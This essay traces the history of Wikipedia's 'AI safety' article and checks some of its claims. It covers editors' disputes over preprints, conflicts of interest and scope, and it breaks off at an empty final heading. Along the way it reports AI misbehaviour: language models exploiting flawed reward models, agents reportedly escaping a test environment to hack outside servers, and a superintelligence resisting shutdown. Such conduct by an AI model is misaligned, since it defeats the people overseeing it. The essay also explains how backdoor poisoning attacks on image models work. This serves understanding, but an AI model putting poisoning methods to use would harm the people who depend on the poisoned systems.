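# The English Wikipedia article "AI safety": its origin, how it surveys the field, and its use as a reference

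## Before the article existed: Wikipedia's rules and its older pages on AI risk, to 2022

The English Wikipedia article "AI safety" covers the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. An editor created it in November 2022. Like other Wikipedia pages, it has no appointed author or editor-in-chief, and anyone may change the text or undo someone else's change.

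This way of working leaves a detailed public record. Wikipedia's software keeps every revision of a page, along with the user name or network address of whoever made it, and anyone can read the old versions. Editors who cite their own work under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline do so knowing that the page history will permanently identify them. Each article also has a talk page, where editors propose and debate changes under dated signatures. Readers can often find out who wanted an article to take its present form and who objected. However, a user name need not be a real name, and Wikipedia does not generally check what editors write about their own jobs.

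### The rules behind the disputes

Most disputes over Wikipedia's coverage of AI risk concern four rules. The neutral point of view rule requires editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in rough proportion to its prominence in those sources. The article itself may not take sides, even when its sources do. Under the April 2024 wording of Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a reliable source is a published one with a reputation for checking facts, preferably independent of the subject. Peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest on scientific topics. Whoever adds a claim must supply the source.

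Blogs, personal websites and other self-published work mostly fail this standard. The policy makes an exception for established experts whose earlier work in the field has appeared in independent publications, with the caution that if information belongs in an encyclopedia, someone else has probably published it independently. Preprints are research papers that authors post publicly before or without peer review, usually on the arXiv server, and they depend on this exception. A November 2025 copy of Wikipedia's information page on citing preprints lists preprints and blog posts as the material for which editors most often invoke the exception. The page explains the rule but is not itself binding.

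Under Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline, an editor has a conflict when an outside role or relationship, whether financial, personal, political or academic, could reasonably be said to undermine their primary duty to the encyclopedia. Editors with a conflict should disclose it and propose changes on the talk page, and the guideline strongly discourages them from editing the affected article directly. Specialists are still welcome to edit in their own fields and may cite their own publications within reason. Wikipedia's page on expert editors limits such citations to work that a third party has published in a reliable source, which excludes an expert's own preprints.

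This section uses the April 2024 wording of the policy and the guideline, which is some years later than the arguments below. In August 2020, editors were already appealing to the expert exception and to the guideline's advice for specialists.

### Several pages for one subject

Before November 2022, a reader who wanted to learn about AI safety had to consult several Wikipedia articles. One of them, "Friendly artificial intelligence", covered an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, had named and promoted. The January 2013 version uses "friendly" as a technical term for AI agents that are safe and useful, and the main concern is machines that might improve themselves too fast for society to keep up.

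In March 2014 an unregistered editor asked for the page's deletion. In the debate (Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, 2014), the nominator argued that most of the references were blog posts or papers on MIRI's own website, and that the article "Machine ethics" already covered the general subject. Another opponent called the idea pseudoscience and accused one of the page's defenders, the philosopher David Pearce, of a conflict of interest, because Pearce had helped to plan the academic anthology he was offering as a source. Pearce replied that he was a critic of friendly AI, and the nominator agreed that the connection did not disqualify the book. An editor called Mark viking then produced four secondary sources. The nominator found that one was by a listed adviser to MIRI, but accepted that the others looked valid. The editor who closed the debate kept the page because contributors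 seemed to be working out its faults. A small circle of specialists had written most of the available sources, and much of that work had never been published in a journal. The same problem arose on another page seven years later.

A separate Wikipedia article, *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, defined its subject as the hypothesis that progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could lead to human extinction or a comparable irreversible catastrophe. It carried a tag, dated May 2018, for reading like a personal essay.

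The technical proposals were in the article "AI control problem". Its November 2020 copy, *AI control problem* (2020), defines the problem as how to build a superintelligent agent that will help its creators and not harm them. It argues that programmers can monitor existing weak systems and switch them off, but that a superintelligence, which by definition surpasses people at solving practical problems, would realize that a shutdown interferes with its goals and be clever enough to resist. It concludes that programmers have to take precautions before they build one.

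The article sorted those precautions into two groups. Alignment means giving the system goals that match human values. Proposals for this ranged from Yudkowsky's philosophical schemes to experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind that used people's judgments to train a program. Capability control means limiting what the system can do, whatever its goals are, for example by running it on an isolated computer (an "AI box"). The article treated capability control as a useful supplement, not a solution. It also had a short passage on existing machines, which it presented as a possible further use for research that was mainly about a machine nobody had built. Its examples were the chatbot Tay, which learned racist language in 2016, and a Tetris program that paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

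### Redrawing the page, 2020 and 2021

Some of the page's editors thought it leaned too far that way. On 7 April 2020 a user called WeyerStudentOfAgrippa posted an outline for a major update on what is now Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*. It proposed a clearer distinction between alignment and capability control, some coverage of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and less emphasis on superintelligence. It also proposed widening the scope to general AI or simply to AI. Rolf H Nelson, another regular editor of the page, replied mostly about where material belonged. Nelson said that the "AI Nanny", a proposed system that would watch over humanity until someone could build a superintelligence safely, should go in the article on regulation, and that the AI box already had its own article.

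On 17 August 2020, the editor SoerenMind proposed a new article called "AI Alignment", which would be more technical than the existing ones and less concerned with superintelligence. SoerenMind's argument was partly about terminology: researchers no longer counted alignment as a branch of control but saw the two as complementary, because a system can have the right goals without anyone controlling it, and people can control a system whose goals are wrong. SoerenMind mentioned having worked in four AI safety labs, and disclosed a current affiliation with a machine learning group at Oxford and past ones with academic safety groups that might have views on the topic.

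Johncdraper, a third regular editor, agreed with the plan but warned that conference papers and preprints might not be enough to support a new page. WeyerStudentOfAgrippa first suggested rewriting "Friendly artificial intelligence", which was badly out of date. The editor then thought it would be simpler to retitle the control page, perhaps as "Technical approaches to AI safety".

Nelson's answer of 19 August came closest to what Wikipedia eventually did. Nelson had the impression that everyone agreed "AI safety" was the modern umbrella term, with alignment and capability control as two subcategories. "AI safety" could then be a single article covering both alignment and other safety topics. Anyone who wanted to split alignment off would first have to say where it ended and whether readers would know which article to open. Nelson added that much of the existing material was already too difficult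 for most readers.

On the disclosure, Nelson held that professional study of a topic is not in itself a conflict of interest, and that Wikipedia encourages experts who do not cite themselves and have no money at stake. This is a slightly generous reading of the guideline, which (in its April 2024 wording) does welcome specialists but also lists academic ties among those that can create a conflict, and leaves editors to judge by common sense how close is too close. Someone who has worked in four labs in a small field and then writes the encyclopedia's account of it has a fairly close connection to the subject. In SoerenMind's favour, the disclosure, a draft and an invitation to criticise it all came before the editing, which is most of what the guideline calls for even from an editor with an admitted conflict. However, SoerenMind made the final changes to the article personally. By May 2024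 the talk page carried a notice, naming nobody, that one of the contributors may have written a source the article cites. "AI safety" itself also received a conflict-of-interest tag in 2023.

Drafts of the revised sections on alignment and capability control appeared on 27 January 2021. SoerenMind asked the others to check the choice of references in particular. WeyerStudentOfAgrippa thought the draft looked okay "from a cursory reading", and on 7 February SoerenMind announced that the update was done. Encyclopedia's *AI Control Problem* (2022), a later repost, preserves the opening and references of a version from about that time, judging by the retrieval date of 7 February 2021 on several references. The problem is now how to build "AI systems" that aid their creators, rather than "a superintelligent agent" as in the November 2020 copy. The need to solve it before superintelligence arrives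 had been the motive for the whole study and is now "one particular concern". The opening's sentences on alignment and capability control did not change.

Nelson approved the update early on 8 February but wanted to restore some prominent views from outside AI control research, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and the reply that people could just unplug the machine. By the end of the month SoerenMind had deleted two such passages, one on using AI systems to police each other and one in a section on scepticism. Nelson, who may have written them, called the views widely held and influential and asked for other opinions. SoerenMind did not much mind restoring the first passage, but thought the article already discussed off switches enough elsewhere. No third editor stepped in to decide. Nelson had the better case under the neutrality rule if the views were as prominent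 in reliable sources as Nelson believed. Under that rule, a view's coverage depends on its prominence in those sources, and if specialists think "just unplug it" is a poor argument, that is a reason to report their answer alongside it.

### The dispute over preprints

Nine hours after Nelson's approval, the editor David Gerard raised a different objection. Gerard wrote that the page cited a lot of arXiv papers that had not passed peer review, which made it seem "puffed-up". If no better sources could be found, Gerard wanted those papers removed, along with the claims they supported.

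SoerenMind replied the same evening, having already removed a good part of the preprints and the claims that relied on them. SoerenMind defended the rest by arguing that some of the most respected work in the field exists only on arXiv, and gave the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describing it as the most cited in AI safety. SoerenMind added that each preprint had a secondary source next to it or in the same paragraph, and that all the preprints' authors were leading researchers at leading groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind. SoerenMind invited Gerard to name the three to five worst cases, but the May 2024 copy of Wikipedia's talk page shows no reply. On 28 February SoerenMind wrote that the warning tag about unreliable sources would come off in a week unless there was further discussion.

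Of the 52 entries in the reference list of Encyclopedia's repost, 13 are arXiv papers and another seven are posts on DeepMind's or OpenAI's own blogs, so more than a third of the list points to places where authors publish without outside review. It is unclear whether this version dates from just before or just after Gerard's objection, so the 13 arXiv papers may be those Gerard saw or those left after the removals. As for Gerard's question about substitutes, the article could have cited the 2017 peer-reviewed conference versions of at least two papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and *The Off-Switch Game*.

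Gerard started with the stronger case under the letter of the rules. Preprints are not reliable sources by default, and SoerenMind had the burden of finding something better. The rules make an exception for experts, but authors qualify by having had earlier work in the field published by independent publications, not by working at a leading lab. Many of these authors would probably have qualified, so removing every preprint would have gone further than the policy required.

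Nelson had drawn a finer distinction in August 2020 while discussing a DeepMind preprint on reward modelling, a method in which an AI system learns from a second model that people have trained to predict their judgments. Nelson was happy to use the preprint for uncontroversial information and for its survey of other people's methods, but wanted a secondary source for the approach it proposed, because experts are poor judges of how much their own proposals matter. Several of the 13 preprints also propose their authors' own methods, including one for training AI through debates that a human judges.

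SoerenMind was therefore right to pair preprints with secondary sources, as long as the secondary sources were independent. Some on the list were, including Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and a survey in a peer-reviewed computing journal. But the list also includes an OpenAI blog post on learning from human preferences, and two of the post's three authors had co-written the preprint on the same work. Such a source helps readers understand the paper but adds no outside judgment of it. Even if every preprint had been paired with an independent source, that would not have settled how much weight each idea deserved. Choosing only leading researchers at leading groups keeps out cranks, but it also lets researchers in the field decide which of their own ideas an encyclopedia should cover.

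### The plan of June 2022

The article "AI control problem" was renamed "AI alignment" sometime between February 2021 and June 2022. SoerenMind approved of the new title because it named one specific issue and reduced the overlap with neighbouring articles, but most of the text still suited the old title. On 1 June 2022 SoerenMind proposed a second rewrite to make the text fit the new one, arguing that alignment had grown from a philosophical subject into a technical one and that its papers now got major media coverage.

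The new version would be organized around the problems researchers were working on, in two groups. The first was outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective. This included teaching it complex values, supervising it on work that people find hard to check, and making it truthful. The second was emergent goals, which are aims, such as seeking power, that a system may acquire in training without anyone choosing them. Johncdraper, who had just published a paper on outer alignment, asked to see that part of the draft. Nelson suggested moving capability control out of the article and into "AI box", and renaming that page.

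This was roughly the boundary that Nelson had asked for two years earlier, and it excluded a good deal. The 2021 reference list includes a survey of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system, and a DeepMind post on making systems robust against them. The June 2022 outline has no heading for such work, for monitoring AI systems in use, or for the laws and institutions around them. Nelson's proposed umbrella article would have had room for all of these topics, but nobody in the June discussion raised the idea again. No editor created a page called "AI safety" until November.

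## The first version, November 2022 to mid-2023: how it divided the field and whether its claims hold

Joshua Clymer created "AI safety" in November 2022, editing under his own name. Most of its early references have retrieval dates between 23 and 28 November, so he was probably still putting it together in the last week of the month. The full text closest to the first revision is a copy from May 2023. A few of the references in that copy have retrieval dates from December 2022 and March 2023, and other editors had six months to change what Clymer wrote, so any given sentence in it may not be his.

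The article was much broader than the page on alignment that SoerenMind and others had been rewriting. It gave some reasons for concern and a history beginning with the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1949, then covered technical research under three headings: robustness (making systems highly reliable), monitoring (anticipating failures and detecting misuse) and alignment (making sure that systems have beneficial objectives). The next parts covered "systemic safety", meaning the institutions and pressures around AI systems, and governance, meaning laws, official guidelines and companies' own rules. This was close to the umbrella article that Nelson had suggested in 2020, but Nelson had expected capability control to be one of its two main subjects, and the new article had no heading for it.

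### Where the scheme came from

All four technical terms match those in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021), which proposed robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety as problems for machine learning (ML) researchers to work on. Two of its four authors were at Berkeley, one at Google and one at OpenAI.

The match extends to subheadings and examples. Both texts illustrate rare failures with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and with a stop sign on an LED display. For hidden vulnerabilities, both use a face-recognition system that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The article's sentence on the flash crash shares eight consecutive words with the paper's ("automated trading systems unexpectedly overreacted to market aberrations"), but its only footnote cites a finance journal. It should have cited the paper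 too. Critics later made accusations about the scheme's origin.

DeepMind's safety team had already divided the field in its first blog post, announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). In that post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system a purpose that matches what its designers want. Robustness means the system can withstand disturbances, and assurance means people can monitor and control it while it runs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in a brief on AI safety. The table compares the article's headings with both schemes. The DeepMind categories fit most closely, though this is partly a matter of judgment.

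| Heading in the May 2023 copy | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan robustness | Black swan and tail risk robustness | Robustness |
| Adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness | Robustness |
| Estimating uncertainty | Calibration; anomaly detection | Assurance |
| Detecting malicious use | Anomaly detection | Assurance |
| Transparency | No separate heading | Assurance |
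| Detecting trojans | Backdoors | Assurance |
| Alignment | Alignment | Specification |
| Cyber defense | ML for cybersecurity | None |
| Improving institutional decision-making | Improved epistemics and decision making | None |
| Facilitating cooperation | One sentence, as a possible future area | None |
| Governance | Outside the paper's scope | None |

The three research headings therefore had some support beyond a single preprint, though not under the same names, while systemic safety had less. In the paper, the term refers fairly narrowly to using machine learning to protect the setting in which AI systems operate, for example with software that finds security holes or helps officials forecast events. The article broadened it by drawing on the policy analysts Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They argued that sorting risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before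 a harm, although the causes often go back much further, to competition or a poor safety culture.

Clymer's article also left out parts of the paper's chapter on monitoring. The May 2023 copy has no section on honest output from language models, or on the chapter's recommendation that large research groups scan their models for dangerous abilities that nobody has yet noticed, such as running malicious code. It does have a long section on transparency, meaning research into how AI systems reach their results.

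The article mentioned the paper only in its footnotes. Its history section described DeepMind's three categories instead of the four that the article used. By March 2026, an editor had added a sentence on the paper to that section.

David Gerard's 2021 complaint about preprints would have applied here too. Of the 76 references before the alignment part, 29 link only to arXiv, and Hendrycks is the first author of four of the 76. Some of the arXiv-only citations were just careless. According to the reference list of Hendrycks and colleagues, two of Hendrycks's papers on spotting unfamiliar inputs had appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2017 and 2019, but the article cited the preprints.

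### What readers could learn from it

The robustness part is clearest on adversarial examples. An image classifier turns the values of thousands of pixels into a score for each possible label. An attacker who can work out how each pixel affects the scores can make many changes, each too small to notice, that together give a wrong label the highest score. The article's illustration came from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which the classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

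The article then applied the idea to language models, a less obvious case. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. With enough training, the language model learns to produce answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model, and it gets worse at the intended task. The reward model therefore has to be robust against the language model it grades, much as a spam filter has to be robust against spammers.

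One sentence in this part is now dated. It says that in "recent work" the changes to images are usually large enough to see, but the three papers it cites first appeared between 2016 and 2018. The sentence was still there in November 2026, although editors had by then removed the other half of the robustness part, on rare events, along with the flash crash.

Under monitoring, the article explained calibration. A system is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence always equals the share of cases in which it is right:

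P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a well-calibrated forecaster, whose "70% chance of rain" comes true 70% of the time. If a diagnostic program labels 1,000 scans with 90% confidence and gets 750 right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a doctor who relies on the stated figure will overrule it too rarely. The May 2023 copy correctly notes that overconfidence tends to be worse in situations unlike those in training, where a doctor most needs an accurate confidence figure.

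The same part covered trojans, also called backdoors, which are vulnerabilities that someone deliberately builds into a system. They have no visible effect until a particular trigger appears, such as the piece of jewellery. Ordinary testing will probably miss them because testers do not know the trigger. An adversarial example exploits a weakness already in the finished system, whereas someone has to plant a trojan before the system is finished.

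The main idea in the part on systemic safety was the "race to the bottom", in which companies or countries compete to build more capable AI and neglect safety until an accident harms them all. The article compared such problems to the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple case, two companies can each work carefully or fast. A company that works fast wins the market if its rival is careful, and avoids losing it if its rival is fast. Each therefore has a reason to work fast whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that they both work carefully.

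This is a model of incentives, and the article gave no historical example of it. Hendrycks and colleagues do give one, attributing the unsafe design of Boeing's 737 MAX to the company's effort to keep pace with competitors. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### The borrowed part on alignment

The alignment part is an excerpt, which means Wikipedia displays it automatically from another article. The text is the opening of "AI alignment", the page that SoerenMind had proposed to rewrite in June 2022. An editor who opens "AI safety" to change this part finds only an instruction to fetch the passage. For instance, the May 2023 copy misspells Stuart Russell's surname in this part, and an editor would have had to correct it in "AI alignment".

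The arrangement saves work and keeps the two articles from contradicting each other on alignment. But it also lets people who have never looked at "AI safety" rewrite one of its main parts, and their changes do not appear in its revision history. In May 2023 the definition of alignment was steering AI systems towards "humans' intended goals, preferences, or ethical principles". By November 2026 it referred to "a person's or group's" goals, which is a different claim about whom an aligned system serves. Anyone who objected to the new wording had to raise this on the other article's talk page.

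Old revisions are also misleading, because Wikipedia fills in the excerpt from the current version of the other page. A 2022 revision of "AI safety" therefore appears with today's text on alignment. For this part, a copy saved at the time is better evidence than Wikipedia's own history.

The excerpt also fits poorly with the rest of the article. It lists the other subfields of AI safety as robustness, monitoring and capability control, but the article has no section on capability control. The mismatched list was still there in November 2026. At least three papers, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, appear twice in the May 2023 reference list because the excerpt includes its own footnotes.

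### Four statements and their sources

The outline was reasonable, but some of the facts were wrong. By November 2026, editors had removed the errors about trojans but left two others.

**Three images or 300**

According to the May 2023 copy, researchers planted a trojan in an image classifier by changing just 3 of its 3 million training images. The claim comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which tested two attacks. Both targeted models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from captioned images by placing each image close to its caption in a shared numerical space.

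The figure of three comes from targeted poisoning. The attacker picks one image and a wrong label, then adds copies of the image to the training data, each paired with a caption that suits the wrong label. With three such pairs among 3 million, the model gave that image the chosen label 40% of the time. The attack uses no trigger and targets a single image, so it is not a trojan as the article defined one.

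For a backdoor attack, Carlini and Terzis overlaid a small checkerboard pattern on many different images and added them to the training data, each paired with a chosen label, so that the model would give that label to any image with the pattern. The attack used 300 images, or 0.01% of the data, and worked about half the time. They trained 32 models for each setting because one model can hold only one such backdoor.

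The article had changed the figure to 300 by March 2025 and still gave that number in November 2026. This is correct for a trojan, but the article still doesn't mention that the attack failed about as often as it worked. "Changing" is also slightly inaccurate, since the attackers added images and left the existing ones alone. Even so, 300 is strikingly low, because earlier comparable backdoor attacks had needed to poison about 1% of the training data, a hundred times as much.

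The same passage in the May 2023 copy also wrongly stated that an attacker must have access to the training data to plant a trojan. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom the passage cites for the jewellery example, point out that an attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The sentence about training data was gone by November 2026.

The section on transparency used a fatal accident to show why it matters that neural networks are "black boxes", systems whose workings people cannot readily interpret. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe after failing to identify her. According to the May 2023 copy, the reason "remains unclear" because the software was a black box. The footnote cites a CNNMoney story dated 19 March 2018, the day after the crash.

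The US National Transportation Safety Board adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019, three years before the Wikipedia article existed. The report includes a timeline of an Uber test car's crash in Tempe, Arizona, based on the car's data. The car was travelling at about 45 mph at night as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds, it repeatedly switched her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other".

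Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been. It then mostly predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to form, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. After the pause, the system was to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

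The car had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let the braking rate increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a stop from about 20 metres per second takes roughly 42 metres.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

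A narrower version of the article's claim might hold. The timeline shows which labels the software assigned but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, and the reason may have been hard to extract from the system. But the rule that discarded her earlier positions and the one-second pause were design choices that investigators could describe in plain English. After the crash, Uber changed the rule and began allowing hard braking to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision. The example therefore illustrates the article's claim poorly, and the article still included it word for word in November 2026.

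The history section dated the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, to 2015. The university announced the launch on 29 August 2016, the date on CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), published the same day, reported a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project to support the launch.

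The error probably came from joining two events in one sentence. The other half of the sentence concerns research grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the only footnote cites the institute's page on those grants, which doesn't support a date for the centre. The November 2026 text still had 2015. The mistake is small, but a reader could easily find the correct date on the centre's website.

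The article represented the sceptics by quoting the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared fears about artificial general intelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars" before anyone had set foot there. In May 2023 it cited a 2017 piece by Michael Shermer in *Scientific American* for the remark. By November 2026 it dated the remark to 2015 and cited NextBigFuture, a technology blog.

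The quotation had not changed. The added date is useful because without it readers might think Ng was responding to much later systems. The new source, a blog, looks weaker than the edited magazine it replaced. The editor may have had a good reason for the change, for example if the blog was closer to the original remark or quoted it more exactly. A recording or transcript from 2015 would be the best source.

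## Disputes over the author, the scope and the framing, mid-2023 to early 2025

In July 2023 an anonymous editor complained on the article's talk page that its headings copied a single source. The headings do closely follow *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which the May 2023 version of the article credited only in footnotes.

An editor called Graywalls added a conflict-of-interest tag to the article, a banner warning readers that a major contributor appears to have a close connection with the subject. Under Wikipedia's instructions, editors should not use the tag merely because someone with a conflict has worked on a page, and whoever adds it should explain on the talk page what is not neutral.

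Clymer replied in August. He addressed funding and volunteering, and defended the division into robustness, monitoring and alignment as the standard one. Funding matters because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, requires paid editors to disclose who pays them, while unpaid connections fall under the milder advice of the conflict-of-interest guideline. His defence of the division is partly right, since DeepMind used similar categories in 2018, but it does not cover systemic safety.

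Alenoach, another editor, judged the text neutral. Then, in November 2023, it emerged in the discussion that Clymer's editing had overlapped with a role at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Dan Hendrycks, the paper's first author, co-founded in 2022 and directs. A participant also proposed moving the notice from the article to the talk page, where editors would see it but most readers would not.

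The overlap is a good reason to speak of a conflict of interest, since the guideline covers outside roles as well as payment. Someone with a role at the centre organised an encyclopedia article around a scheme by the centre's director. This does not show that the centre commissioned or paid for the article, and both claims remain suspicions.

The text also does not read like promotion. In May 2023 the centre published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and several heads of AI companies signed. An editor who wanted to advertise the centre could easily have added the statement, but the October 2023 copy does not mention it or the centre.

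That copy, dated 5 October, has a new sentence in the history section that introduces *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and lists its four research directions. Somebody therefore added the sentence between May and early October, perhaps in response to the July complaint. In the same months, editors removed "Black swan robustness", one of the headings closest to the paper's wording.

The proposal to move the notice was sensible. Future editors needed to know about the connection, but readers would have learned little from a banner over a text that nobody had shown to be biased. The new sentence was more useful to readers, although it omitted the fact that the article's outline came from the paper.

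### Workers and language models

In May 2024 Alenoach also had a dispute over scope with John P. Sadowski, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), about a section called "Hazards to workers". The October 2023 copy has no such section, and the article had none in November 2026.

The article's first sentence supports including the topic, because it defines AI safety as a field that tries to prevent "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" of AI. A warehouse robot that injures someone, or software that sets a dangerous pace of work, fits that definition. NIOSH is also independent of the AI companies, unlike many of the article's sources.

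However, Wikipedia already covered these hazards in a separate article, and few of the researchers who say they work on AI safety study them. An article that covered every harm from AI would overlap with half a dozen others. A short summary with a link to the longer article would have met both concerns. Sadowski, too, had a connection to the subject through his job, as the people who know most about a topic often do.

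A section on large language models lasted longer. Its main source was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system that joins word sequences from its training data based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Because the output is fluent, readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust it too much.

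Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who were concerned with harm that existing models were already doing, also objected to the energy and money that large models consume. They criticised training data scraped from the internet because it over-represents the views of people who already dominate public discussion. They wanted developers to consider the energy and money required before building a model, and to select and document the data carefully.

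The section was absent in October 2023, present in March 2025 and gone again in the March 2026 copy. A short passage under adversarial robustness kept its points about security, covering stolen models, misinformation and prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input to get round its safety measures). Two footnotes in that passage have a retrieval date of 12 December 2025, so an editor probably made the change around then.

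There was a reasonable case for breaking the section up, because its heading named a technology while the others named problems or lines of research, and the article already discussed language models under several of those. But editors kept the security points and dropped the social criticism. In November 2026 the list of current risks still covered bias with one word and a footnote, and the article had nothing on AI's energy use.

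### How the article ranks the risks

The article's opening hardly changed in its first year or so. The openings of the May 2023, October 2023 and February 2024 copies all define the field by the harms it tries to prevent and describe it as including machine ethics and alignment, "which aim to make AI systems moral and beneficial". None mentions existential risk.

By October 2024 the opening had a new sentence describing the field as "particularly concerned with existential risks posed by advanced AI models". A neighbouring sentence, about safety measures not keeping pace with AI's abilities, cites a magazine story that an editor retrieved on 2 June 2024. The two sentences may have been added together, but there is no proof of this. By March 2026 the opening no longer mentioned machine ethics, and it described the aim of alignment as ensuring that systems "behave as intended".

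The section headed "Motivations" moved in a different direction. In May 2023 it began with surveys of researchers' fears about catastrophe. A list of risks followed in three groups:

- current risks: failures of critical systems, bias and surveillance
- emerging risks: unemployment, digital manipulation and weapons
- "speculative" risks: losing control of future artificial general intelligence

By October 2023 the section included a picture of ways in which a misaligned AI might seek power. By March 2026 the picture was gone, the list of risks came first, and the surveys had moved down under a new subheading, "Existential safety". Editors had also added cyberattacks and bioterrorism to the list's emerging risks, and permanent dictatorship to its speculative ones. The footnotes for all three additions have the retrieval date 23 March 2024.

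The opening gave existential risk more prominence, but the next section gave it less. In 2026 the article said that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk, and a few lines later that the main example of it is speculative. Both statements can be true, because researchers may reasonably spend most of their effort on an uncertain danger if the possible loss is large enough, but the article doesn't make that argument.

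The footnote for the word "speculative" cites Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which only weakly supports it. Carlsmith breaks the danger into a chain of premises, gives each a rough probability and multiplies them. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. He presents these figures as subjective guesses, but he was also trying to estimate the risk numerically instead of giving it a vague label.

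The labels also looked dated by November 2026. The article still called AI-enabled cyberattacks "emerging", though the same text described an attacker who had used AI agents that year to break into at least 27 organisations. It still called loss of control "speculative", though its history section described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside servers. The second label is not strictly wrong, because the sentence refers to a future general intelligence and those agents were not one, but it does need explaining.

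### Two survey figures

The article supports its account of expert opinion with two numbers. The first is the 5% probability that the median AI researcher gave to an "extremely bad" outcome of advanced AI, such as human extinction. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less and half gave 5% or more, so the figure is not a consensus.

It goes back to a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2018), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which 352 authors from two machine learning conferences answered. They had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among possible outcomes. The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one.

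The article attributes the 5% to "two surveys" but cites only this paper in the footnote. The other survey must be the 2022 one by the research group AI Impacts, which the article cites in the previous sentence and which also had a median of 5%.

The second number comes from a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 37% of whom agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly lead to a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The article leaves out the words "this century", which were in the original statement. The figure also measures something different from the first. It is a share of people and cannot be read as a probability, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might call a catastrophe plausible, and so might someone who expects it.

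In 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

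The same survey gives reason to be cautious about such numbers. Its respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. The answers differ by 69 years, although the two questions are nearly the same. Researchers who build AI systems have no record of accurate forecasts on this subject, and those who reply to a survey may not be typical.

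For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to investigate the reasons for the spread. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts knew the fewest such concepts. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may seek them out. The sample is also small.

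None of this makes the article's figures wrong, but in November 2026 the passage still relied on surveys from 2016 and 2022, although the borrowed part on alignment cited the larger survey in a footnote. The only more recent estimate in the text came from one person, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

### What counts as AI safety

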